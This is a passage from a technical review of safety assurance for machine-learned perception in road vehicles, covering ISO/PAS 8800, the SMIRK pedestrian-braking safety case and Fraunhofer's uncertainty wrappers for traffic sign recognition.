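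The requirement does not prescribe a formula. For the example dataset, a team could report the share of boxes on which annotators disagree as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. It could also report the distance of 0.22 between the dataset and the target mix of weather and light as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Neither figure gives the probability that the detector will miss someone, but an assessor would learn more from them than from a tag completeness of 0.99.

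ISO took up much of this programme. The annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 include a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, and the main text has a clause on data requirements and their verification. The headings mention uncertainty mainly in connection with requirements and models. Besides clause 9.5.2, ISO's draft of August 2024 has a heading on "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models". No heading in the clause on data mentions uncertainty. A carmaker can still quantify uncertainty for a dataset as part of the dataset safety analysis, and can add estimates from a runtime method such as an uncertainty wrapper once the car is on the road.

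### Targets for highly automated driving

Deriving dataset requirements from vehicle hazards depends on having an acceptable error rate for the AI component. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that no existing standard explains how to obtain this rate for highly automated driving. They describe the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In their reading, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable error rates and assigned one to the AI component. ISO 21448 calls for this division but is vague about how to do it.

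The problem is smaller when a driver supervises the car. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that can be allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can usually correct a gentle drift. A carmaker can demonstrate that rate in road tests. If nobody is watching, the tolerable rate is so low that demonstrating it on the road would take a large fleet many years.

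Hawkins's example supports the objection. The analysis produces "a permissible number of stop sign misses", but the report never gives the number, so a reader can't check whether 95% of frames is strict enough.

According to ISO's introduction, hazard and risk analysis are outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and belong to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or, for automated driving, ISO/TS 5083. The omission is therefore deliberate, but that doesn't help a carmaker that finds no method in ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. ISO/TS 5083 was still in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems, and *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists ISO/TS 5083 as covering both safety and cybersecurity for AI.

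In a paper on hands-off driving, Abbaspour and colleagues propose closing the gap iteratively. Engineers give each requirement a measurable target, estimate the resulting risk in tests and compare it with a limit for the vehicle, for example one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements. To show with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit, a test fleet would have to drive about three million kilometres without an undesired event.

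The figures also show how much work it takes to divide the risk. The module that decides whether the car is on a suitable road may make one false classification in ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 km. The vehicle meets its limit only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event, and someone has to justify that factor. A further target requires 99% of classifications to be correct. If the module classifies the road five times per second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and the 99% target would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. That is 1,800 times as many as the first target allows, so only the first target limits the risk.

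Werling and colleagues divide the risk by designing the car with redundant sensors and measuring each one. In their example, a camera, a lidar and a radar vote, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the limited sample, the estimated failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. Even the sensor that never failed gets a probability above zero. The vote fails if at least two sensors fail together:

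p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing only the combined system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many encounters. Engineers could work backwards by setting each sensor a target of a few misses per 1,000 encounters and deriving dataset requirements from that target.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If heavy spray blinded all three sensors in one of 10,000 encounters, the failure probability would rise tenfold to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A test with 1,000 encounters would probably not include such a case.

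The objection is convincing, but it doesn't affect all of ISO/PAS 8800 equally. Without a vehicle-level target, a team can still discover that rainy nights are scarce or that the test set contains frames close to those in the training set, but it can't work out how many rainy nights are enough.

### Revision as a multi-part standard

ISO began work on the specification in September 2021 and marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publication. In March, ISO received proposals for a series of full International Standards under the number 8800. An alternative plan to revise the text as a specification in several parts ended at the proposal stage. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of the series as projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements and the safety lifecycle.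 Registration is an early stage, so the 2024 text remains current.

The general requirements will apply to any AI technology, and later parts can refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. Detailed rules for datasets might therefore move to one of those parts. A carmaker that cites ISO/PAS 8800 in a contract should state the edition, because the clause numbers will change and the list of properties may too.

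Work on two technical reports began on 2 June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Either could show step by step how to derive targets for a perception component, from the acceptable risk of the vehicle down to the number of images.

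## SMIRK: a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its developers published the code, the images and the safety case for its machine-learned part, so readers can trace a hazard to the training data. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present the case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and believe it is the first complete and open safety case for a learned component in driver assistance. It came out of a two-year Swedish project between research institutes and engineering firms. The *Software Quality Journal* published the paper in 2023, before ISO/PAS 8800 existed.

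### A brake for empty country roads

SMIRK uses a radar and one forward-facing camera, and works in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and software calculates the time until the car would hit it.
2. If that time is less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If the network finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the figure resembles the training data.
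4. A rule engine applies sanity checks, such as that pedestrians don't fly.
5. If the detection passes, the car brakes at full power.

The operational design domain is narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete a whole safety case, but the choice also removes nearly all questions of input quality.

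A hazard workshop identified two dangers. If the system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian could die, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, where the system brakes although no pedestrian is there, could also be fatal, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. The team therefore treats ghost braking as a serious hazard in its own right, which explains much of the design.

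The team also rated each ISO/IEC 25010 characteristic as low, medium or high priority, and added fairness and interpretability. It gave high priority to functional suitability, reliability and fairness. The team used the quality model as a checklist and got the numerical limits from elsewhere.

### AMLAS and the numerical requirements

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. The six stages are scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a piece of the argument, and together they require 34 documents, datasets and other items. According to Abbaspour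 and colleagues, the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 similarly begins with constructing the assurance argument.

SMIRK's learned component has six performance requirements, which apply once the time to collision is below four seconds:

- It detects at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
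- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one frame.
- It places pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 cm of their true position.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

The 80-metre range makes sense because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The requirement on consecutive frames limits persistent misses. Under four robustness requirements, the component must also work throughout the domain and for pedestrians of any upright pose, size and appearance, but these requirements have no numerical targets of their own.

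The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions. Werling and colleagues found the same gap in ISO/PAS 8800.

### Data requirements and their checks

Scripts generated all the images in the simulator. Each of eight human figures moves through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, for a total of 4,928 scenarios in the *SMIRK Dataset* from RISE, the Swedish research institute that led the project. Another 100 scenarios show basic shapes, such as cones and spheres, crossing the road.

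The team sorted its data requirements under four properties, compared with nine in ISO/PAS 8800:

| Property | Main requirements | How the team checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Road images from the car's own camera position, within the domain, with at most one pedestrian of a plausible type | Review of the scripts and a sample of images |
| Completeness | All conditions and pedestrian types in the domain, paces from standing to 15 km/h, all angles, distances from 10 to 100 metres, partial views, effects of system failures | Plots of distances, positions and box shapes, plus automated range checks |
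| Balance | Fair shares by gender and age, and images both with and without pedestrians | Comparison with Swedish population and accident statistics, and a code review |
| Accuracy | Boxes that contain the whole pedestrian and are at most 10% too large, with correct labels | Reliance on the simulator's own labels, and inspection of a sample |

The evidence for completeness has gaps. The data must include people standing still, but the scripts move every figure at 1 to 4 m/s. Borg and colleagues cite the variety of bounding-box shapes as evidence that the data covers different paces. That variety suggests moving arms and legs, but it doesn't show that anyone stands still. The scripts also vary only the figure and its movement, so they don't seem to produce the required examples of system failures. Because none of the completeness requirements sets a minimum number of images, a handful could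 satisfy most of them.

The dataset's demographic balance differs between its parts. Overall, 12.5% of the scenarios with people show children, 50% men and 37.5% women. These shares are close to those among pedestrian deaths in Sweden (12%, 57% and 31%), with the share of women raised for fairness. But the team put different pedestrians in each set to keep the tests independent. The network was trained on two men and a woman, all adults in ordinary or business clothes. The verification set, which the developers never used, contains a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This makes the test demanding, but it also means that the training data included no children.

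Accurate labels are easier to produce in a simulator, which tracks the position of every figure and needs no annotators. Even so, Borg and colleagues found a label that was too large, probably because of a single pixel below a pedestrian's arm. As a result, a reasonable detection counted as a false positive.

### An autoencoder as a safety cage

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising input that differs from the data a model learned from. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Having learned only from training images, it should reconstruct familiar figures well and strange ones badly. The error is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the input x and the reconstruction x′:

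e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If e exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and leaves the driving to the human. A rejected object stays rejected in all later frames.

The team set the threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly equalled the number of known outliers in the validation set. Those outliers were all cylinders, which appear in about 0.23% of the development images, or about 64 of the 27,843 validation images. This method fixes how many images to reject but does not limit how many of them show real pedestrians.

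At first, the autoencoder received the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object changed the total error too little. The team therefore switched to the contents of the detected box, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian. This helps SMIRK reject cones but probably makes it much less able to detect that the car has left its intended conditions. The autoencoder was also unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects less than 10 metres away.

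This mechanism, called the safety cage, examines only objects that YOLOv5 has already detected. It can prevent ghost braking, but it can't recover a pedestrian YOLOv5 missed, and it adds a miss whenever it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian.

### Results on the verification images

Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the final tests on 208,884 images:

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With autoencoder |
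|---|---|---|---|
| Detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, well within the limit. The reported detection rates understate performance because the denominator includes images without pedestrians. Among images that show a person, YOLOv5 alone detected 99.9% and the combined system 98.0%.

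YOLOv5 alone exceeded the limit on false positives, although the team had set its score threshold to give a rate of exactly 0.1% on the validation images. The only non-human objects in those images were cylinders, and the network mistook new shapes such as pyramids for pedestrians. With the autoencoder, the system rejected every basic shape. The remaining false positives were mostly distant children whose predicted boxes overlapped the labels too little to count as correct detections, and braking for them would have been correct.

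Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements. However, the combined system's result for consecutive misses, 2.3%, passes only because their results table uses a limit of 3%. The written requirement of 99% allows only 1%, so the system fails it.

### The child and the construction worker

The team also tested slices, which are subsets of the images that share a feature such as distance or type of pedestrian:

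| Slice | Images | Misses by YOLOv5 alone | Misses with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer than 50 m | 92,028 | 165 | 2,927 |
| Running | 58,267 | 716 | 1,882 |
| Walking | 149,617 | 3,538 | 5,134 |
| Cut off by the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |
| Man (construction worker) | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome slice. Of the misses, 4,035 occurred beyond 80 metres, where a child covers only a few pixels and the requirements don't apply. Within 80 metres, the system detected 99.4% of children. The team recorded the long-range weakness in its log of erroneous behaviour, which seems reasonable.

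Pedestrians at the edge of the image are a greater concern, because the combined system missed 22% of them. The camera sees only about 4 metres to each side at a distance of 10 metres, so this slice includes people about to step in front of the car. Borg and colleagues expected the result, because partly hidden people are hard to detect, and logged it as well. No requirement sets a limit for this slice, so the 22% miss rate did not count as a failure.

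The construction worker is the most serious case, and the paper doesn't discuss him. Adding the autoencoder caused 2,762 new misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. The verification set has about 29,000 images of each figure within 50 metres, so the system misses the worker in 8% to 9% of the images of him, which is above the 7% limit. The exact rate depends on whether the denominator includes images without people. The average is only 3.2% because the system rarely misses the woman and the child at that range.

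This is probably because his work clothes look unlike anything in the training set, and an autoencoder rejects unfamiliar inputs. The misses also come in runs, since the number of five-frame sequences with at least two misses rose from 201 to 3,499. The team's table linking requirements to data lists consecutive misses as unrelated to any data requirement, but adding construction workers to the training data might well reduce them.

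Within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false positive removed. That could still be the right choice if ghost braking is much harder for a driver to control than a missed detection. But the safety case doesn't weigh the two numbers against each other, and most of the misses were of a road worker.

### Braking tests in the simulator

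To test the complete system, the team divided conditions such as distance, speed and direction into ranges, which gave 2,430 possible combinations with pedestrians. It selected 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values, and 13 more with basic shapes. It then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

SMIRK braked in all 25 basic pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. The slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, about half the time allowed. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, it slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting them. Both tests counted as passes because the criterion was whether SMIRK started to brake.

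The second collision needs an explanation. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the start, it would have hit the runner at roughly 6 m/s. The team found no delay between the radar's first warning and the braking, but this measurement would not detect a late warning from the radar.

### Measurement and judgement in the argument

| AMLAS stage | Claim | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component has the right safety requirements | Hazard workshop |
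| Requirements | The detailed requirements cover both hazards | Formal group inspection of the document |
| Data management | The data are sufficient | Formal inspection, plots and automated checks |
| Model learning | The model is suitable and properly trained | Internal tests and a log of design decisions |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on new images | Independent tests |
| Deployment | The component works in the complete system | 76 simulated scenarios and the safety cage |

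The first two stages rest on expert judgement. The inspections were thorough, and the team used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained, much as double labelling helps estimate how many boxes are missing. But reviewers still have to rely on judgement to decide whether 93% is strict enough.

Measured data quality supports only part of the third stage. The team measured distances, positions, box shapes and the shares of men, women and children. It is again a matter of judgement whether these are the right properties and whether three training figures are enough. The last three stages rely mainly on measured performance, although people decided which slices to test and what counts as a pass.

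The safety case in "Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" is narrower than the title suggests. RISE restricts it to the machine-learned part and assumes that the surrounding development satisfies ISO 26262. RISE also provides no assurance for outside software tools and prohibits any use of SMIRK in real vehicles.

### From the simulator to the road

The verification stage includes the claim that the test platform represents the platform on which SMIRK will operate. This is true by design because SMIRK operates only in the simulator, but it would be one of the hardest claims to support for a real car.

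Borg and colleagues acknowledge several differences between the simulator and real roads. Little varies in the simulated background except the clouds, and objects appear only if a script adds them. A real road has bins, posters, dogs and shadows, any of which a detector might mistake for a person. All simulated pedestrians share one radar signature and all shapes share another, simpler one, which may have affected the system tests. In earlier work, they ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results. They expect SMIRK's requirements to transfer to real vehicles, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most.

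The number of images can also give a false impression of certainty. The 208,884 verification images show three human figures in 1,848 scripted scenarios, so they provide a lot of evidence about distances and angles but very little about how people's appearance varies. A second construction worker in different clothes could produce quite different results.

Simulation is better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If a system misses a worker in perfect simulated daylight on an empty road, engineers should fix the fault before any road test, but detecting the worker in those conditions doesn't establish much about how the system would perform on a wet street in town.

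### Later criticism and newer safety cases

SMIRK's detector, YOLOv5, is now old, and the system's scores matter less than its documentation. In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson offer the system to other researchers as a platform for work on testing and requirements. A later project extended the dataset from single pedestrians to groups that merge and split while crossing.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) criticizes AMLAS for always basing safety requirements on a model's performance and robustness. SMIRK fits that description, since no requirement covers how well the system estimates its own uncertainty. The autoencoder only accepts or rejects a figure, without giving the probability that a detection is wrong. Another criticism, from *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), is the lack of tools for managing the evidence and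 generating the safety case. Such tools could catch errors like the mismatch between the 1% and 3% limits.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, object more fundamentally that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. Borg and colleagues relied on tests because formal proof methods were less mature for networks as complex as YOLOv5. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse why assurance arguments for AI remain uncertain. They propose combining several extensions to conventional methods, but expect this to reduce the gaps in assurance only partly.

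Newer work addresses some of SMIRK's weaknesses. Hawkins's stop-sign case uses real photographs instead of simulated scenes. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes FAME, a runtime monitor that checks a perception system against formal specifications and puts the car into a safe state when it detects a failure. FAME is meant to catch AI failures that give no warning, including the missed detections that SMIRK's safety cage never examines.

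*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example. The researchers plan to train a physical robot in simulation and then deploy it in the real world. They would then have to justify applying simulated evidence to real-world operation, a step SMIRK avoids.

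## Uncertainty wrappers for traffic sign recognition

An uncertainty wrapper estimates the probability that each output of a learned model is wrong, without changing the model. SMIRK's autoencoder can't provide this estimate. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) developed the method, and Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced it in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, using traffic sign recognition as the example.

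A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, gives an example in which a recogniser reports a speed limit of 50 km/h in three situations. For each, the wrapper gives an upper bound on the chance that the output is wrong, at a confidence level of 99.99%. The bound is 0.2% in Mannheim on a dry day and 1.7% at the same spot in rain of 7 mm per hour. In New York, where the recogniser was not intended to be used, the bound is 100%, which gives no assurance.

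### An estimate from outside the model

Neural networks already attach a score to each output, but the scores usually come from the training data and tend to be too optimistic. Kläs gives another reason for estimating uncertainty separately. Training may well make a network insensitive to information about an image's low resolution, because that information doesn't help identify the sign, but it is valuable for judging how far to trust the answer.

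Here, "uncertainty" means only the probability of one specified failure, which for traffic signs is usually that the model assigns the wrong class. A wrapper built for that failure gives no information about others, such as assigning a sign to the wrong lane.

### Splitting the test images by error rate

Developers start by choosing quality factors, which are conditions that might make the recogniser perform worse, such as rain, darkness, motion blur or dirt on the lens. The car must be able to measure each one while driving. For rain, it could use a rain sensor or a small network that detects rain in the image.

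They then run the recogniser on labelled images and record each image's quality factors and whether the output was right. An algorithm uses these records to build a decision tree. It finds the split, such as "more than 2 mm of rain per hour", that best separates right outputs from wrong ones, then repeats the search on each resulting group. The final groups, called leaves, contain images with similar error rates.

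Error rates from the images that shaped the tree would be too optimistic. The developers therefore pass a separate set of calibration images through the finished tree, count the errors in each leaf, and prune leaves with too few images. An invented tree might give these results:

| Leaf | Calibration images | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, sharp image | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.3% |
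| Dry, blurred image | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Rain, daylight | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Rain, dark | 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |

The wrapper reports the upper bound. For a leaf without errors, the bound is easy to derive. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

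For a leaf with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3% with 1,000 images and 5.8% with 50. If a leaf has errors, the bound is the error rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many errors or fewer.

The leaf for dark, rainy conditions has no errors, but its bound is higher than that of the blurred leaf, which has eight. A shortage of data therefore raises the reported uncertainty, as does a stricter confidence level. To reach the poster's 0.2% at 99.99% confidence, a leaf needs about 4,600 images with no errors.

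On the road, the car measures the quality factors, follows the tree to a leaf and looks up the stored bound. This takes very little computing time, and an engineer can read the path through the tree to see why the bound is high.

### Outside the intended scope

The bounds apply only to the kind of driving the calibration images came from. Kläs describes an application scope by place, time and subject, for example all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. The wrapper estimates separately how likely it is that the current input lies outside this scope. A GPS position outside Germany shows that it does. The date also matters, because the scope doesn't include signs introduced after 2016.

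Kläs and Sembach had no representative sample of everything outside the scope, so they assumed that outputs there are never correct. An output can then be right only if the input is in scope and the model gets it right. If u_q is the uncertainty from the tree and u_s the probability of being out of scope, the combined uncertainty is

u = 1 − (1 − u_q)(1 − u_s)

If there is a 2% chance that the car has left the scope, the dry, sharp leaf with its bound of 0.3% gives a combined uncertainty of 1 − 0.997 × 0.98, or about 2.3%. Most of that comes from the scope estimate, so collecting more calibration images for this leaf would hardly help. The New York result follows from the same rule, since u_s = 1 makes u = 1 whatever the tree gives.

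The assumption is pessimistic, which is the safer way to be wrong, because a German recogniser would probably identify many stop signs abroad. The 2% figure is the weaker point, because it is hard to obtain an upper bound with 95% confidence for situations that nobody has sampled. If both inputs to the formula are such bounds, they hold together with at least 90% confidence.

GPS also can't detect unfamiliar signs or a new camera. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) demonstrates a more general monitor that compares recent images with the training data:

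1. Engineers corrupt test images with effects such as blur and fog, and arrange them in 1,500 batches of 50 images with decreasing accuracy.
2. For each batch, software measures the statistical distance between the network's internal activity on these images and its activity on the training data.
3. A fitted curve converts the distance into an expected error rate.
4. In use, the monitor measures the distance for each new batch and reads the result off the curve.

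The values were between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of German traffic signs and between 0.88 and 1.00 for photographs of house numbers. House numbers are an easy test because they look quite different from traffic signs. A second test used a person detector trained on everyday photographs. Batches of such photographs scored 0.01 to 0.15, and street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset scored 0.43 to 0.47.

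The monitor gives one value per batch. At ten frames per second, a batch of 50 images takes five seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres. The monitor can detect that the car has entered unfamiliar surroundings, but it is too slow to assess a single sign. Its output also doesn't fit the combination rule directly, because the curve predicts an error rate, while u_s should be the probability of being out of scope. If the tree already accounts for blur and fog, using the curve's value as u_s would count them twice.

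### Hard boundaries in the tree

A decision tree's uncertainty estimate can change abruptly. If the tree splits at 15 metres, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 metres may get very different estimates, although the detector receives almost the same image. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) tested five ways of smoothing these jumps.

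The study used pedestrian detection in the CARLA driving simulator, with YOLOv3 as the detector. The pedestrians were in a town, up to 25 metres away. The training data had 1.2 million cases, spread evenly over all weather conditions. The calibration and evaluation sets had about 400,000 cases each, with weather drawn from ten years of German records. A detection counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.25.

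One alternative was a random forest, which averages many trees. Fuzzy and soft trees send each case down several branches, with a weight for each. For example, a case near the boundary between leaves with uncertainties of 5% and 15% gets 10% if the two leaves have equal weight. Gerber and colleagues also tested ensembles of fuzzy trees and of soft trees.

They compared the methods by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated uncertainty and the outcome, where a wrong output counts as 1 and a right one as 0. An estimate of 0.1 adds 0.01 if the output is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The score has three parts:

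Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance depends only on the detector's error rate. Resolution is higher when the uncertainty estimates separate reliable outputs from unreliable ones. Unreliability measures how far the estimates are from the observed error rates, and overconfidence is the part of unreliability that comes from estimates that are too low.

| Method | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
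|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.122 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Ensemble of soft trees | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.108 |

All five alternatives smoothed the boundaries, but only the random forest improved on the single tree's Brier score, by about 2%. Gerber and colleagues consider the forest less attractive in many cases because its estimates were much less reliable.

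Part of that difference is probably an artefact of how the Brier score is split. Unreliability compares an estimate with the error rate among cases that received the same estimate. A single tree gives thousands of cases the same estimate, but a soft tree gives nearly every case a different one. The error rate in a group of one is either 0 or 1, so even a perfect estimate of 0.1 looks unreliable. Unreliability makes up almost the entire Brier score for the soft trees, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Grouping similar estimates first would make the comparison fairer.

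The single tree has other advantages for a safety argument. Its estimate is a bound for one group of counted cases, whereas an average over several leaves has no such direct meaning. It is also easier to check, since up to 256 leaves can contribute to one estimate in a fuzzy tree with eight levels of splits.

Another option is to leave cases near a boundary undecided. *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (2026) tests this on general benchmark data. On mouse protein data, an ordinary tree was right in 71.6% of cases. One variant left 34% of cases undecided and was right in 80.0% of the rest. A wrapper could use the higher of the two neighbouring uncertainty bounds for undecided cases, but this would make the car more cautious in many situations.

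### Ten images of the same sign

A car approaching a sign photographs it many times, and combining the results from these images should reduce errors. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the wrapper to such series of images.

Their data came from a public set of 1,307 image series, each with about 30 images of one physical German traffic sign. They used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. The images had no weather information, so they added nine kinds of degradation, including rain, darkness, haze, dirt and a steamed-up lens. For calibration and testing, they drew the conditions from 2.7 million realistic combinations of German weather and street locations, made 28 versions of each series, and kept ten consecutive images from each.

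The network misclassified 7.89% of these images. A majority vote over the images seen so far, with ties going to the most recent answer, reduced the average error rate to 5.57%. By the tenth image, the error rate was 3.69%.

The vote also needs an uncertainty estimate. If each of five images has an uncertainty of 10% and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But a steamed-up lens affects all five images, so this figure is far too low. Taking the lowest of the individual estimates avoids the multiplication but tends to select estimates that are too optimistic. Taking the highest is safe but loses the benefit of having several images.

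Groß and colleagues instead gave the decision tree four additional factors:

- the share of images that agree with the current majority;
- the number of images so far;
- the number of different answers;
- the sum of the certainties (1 minus the uncertainty) of the images that agree.

If five images give 50, 50, 80, 50 and 50, each with 10% uncertainty, the factors are 0.8, 5, 2 and 3.6. The tree uses the calibrated series to learn how often the vote is wrong with such values, and it does not assume that the images in a series are independent.

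| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single images, original wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, original wrapper | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Vote, product of uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, lowest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Vote, highest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, wrapper with the four factors | 0.0356 | 0 |

Voting alone accounts for about half of the improvement from 0.0661 to 0.0356, because it makes the outputs themselves more accurate. The additional factors account for the rest, and two of them, the share of agreement and the sum of certainties, were enough to reach 0.0356. Multiplying the uncertainties gave a better Brier score than keeping the original wrapper but by far the worst overconfidence, so the Brier score alone is a poor guide to safety.

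Groß and colleagues state that the extended wrapper was best on every measure, but in their figures the original wrapper on single images had slightly lower unreliability (0.00094 compared with 0.00101). They also left out the scope estimate, because all the images were within scope. The study therefore supports the treatment of input quality but not the complete wrapper.

### What the confidence level guarantees

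The extended wrapper gave 65.9% of the cases its lowest uncertainty, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. This bound applies to the average error rate of all inputs that reach the same leaf, so a particular sign can have a higher chance of being misread. For example, a faded sign that is likely to be misread may reach the same leaf as a clean new sign that is almost certain to be read correctly.

A 95% confidence level means that if engineers repeated the calibration many times with fresh random samples, the bound would be below the leaf's true error rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. A tree with 20 leaves could therefore easily have one bound that is too low. Confidence levels of 99.9% or 99.99% make this unlikely, but they lead to higher bounds or require more calibration data.

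The guarantee fails if the calibration images don't represent the car's use. Suppose the recogniser misreads 0.2% of near signs and 3% of distant ones, and both end up in the same leaf because the tree doesn't split by distance. If 5% of the signs in the calibration data are distant, the leaf's error rate is 0.34%. If 40% are distant in use, it is 1.3%. Adding more calibration images with the same mix would make the 0.34% estimate more precise but no closer to 1.3%.

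The tree protects against changes in how often the factors it splits on occur. If the car drives in rain more often than in the calibration data, more cases reach the rain leaves, but the bounds in those leaves remain valid. The calibration data still need to be representative for all factors the tree leaves out.

The bound also assumes that cases are independent, but images of the same sign are not. Suppose the 1,000 error-free images in the dry, sharp leaf show only 33 signs, about 30 images each. If the classifier gets either all of a sign's images right or all of them wrong, the leaf contains 33 independent cases, and its 95% bound is 8.7% instead of 0.3%.

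The traffic sign study has this weakness too. Its calibration set contains 392 × 28 × 10 = 109,760 images but only 392 physical signs. Even if the recogniser had read all 392 signs correctly, the upper bound on its error rate at 99.9% confidence, calculated from the number of signs, would be 1.7%, more than twice the reported 0.72%. Counting only signs is the most pessimistic approach, because the 28 versions of each series have different weather and so add some information. The test on 392 other signs found no overconfidence, which is reassuring, but those signs came from the same benchmark and their images were artificially degraded in the same way.

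The same problem arises in medicine. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) calibrated a wrapper for blood-cell classification on 2.3 million measurements from 33 donors. In both settings, developers could take one case per sign or donor, or use a statistical method that treats each sign or donor as a cluster. Either approach would give bounds that are higher but easier to defend.

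### Conformal prediction

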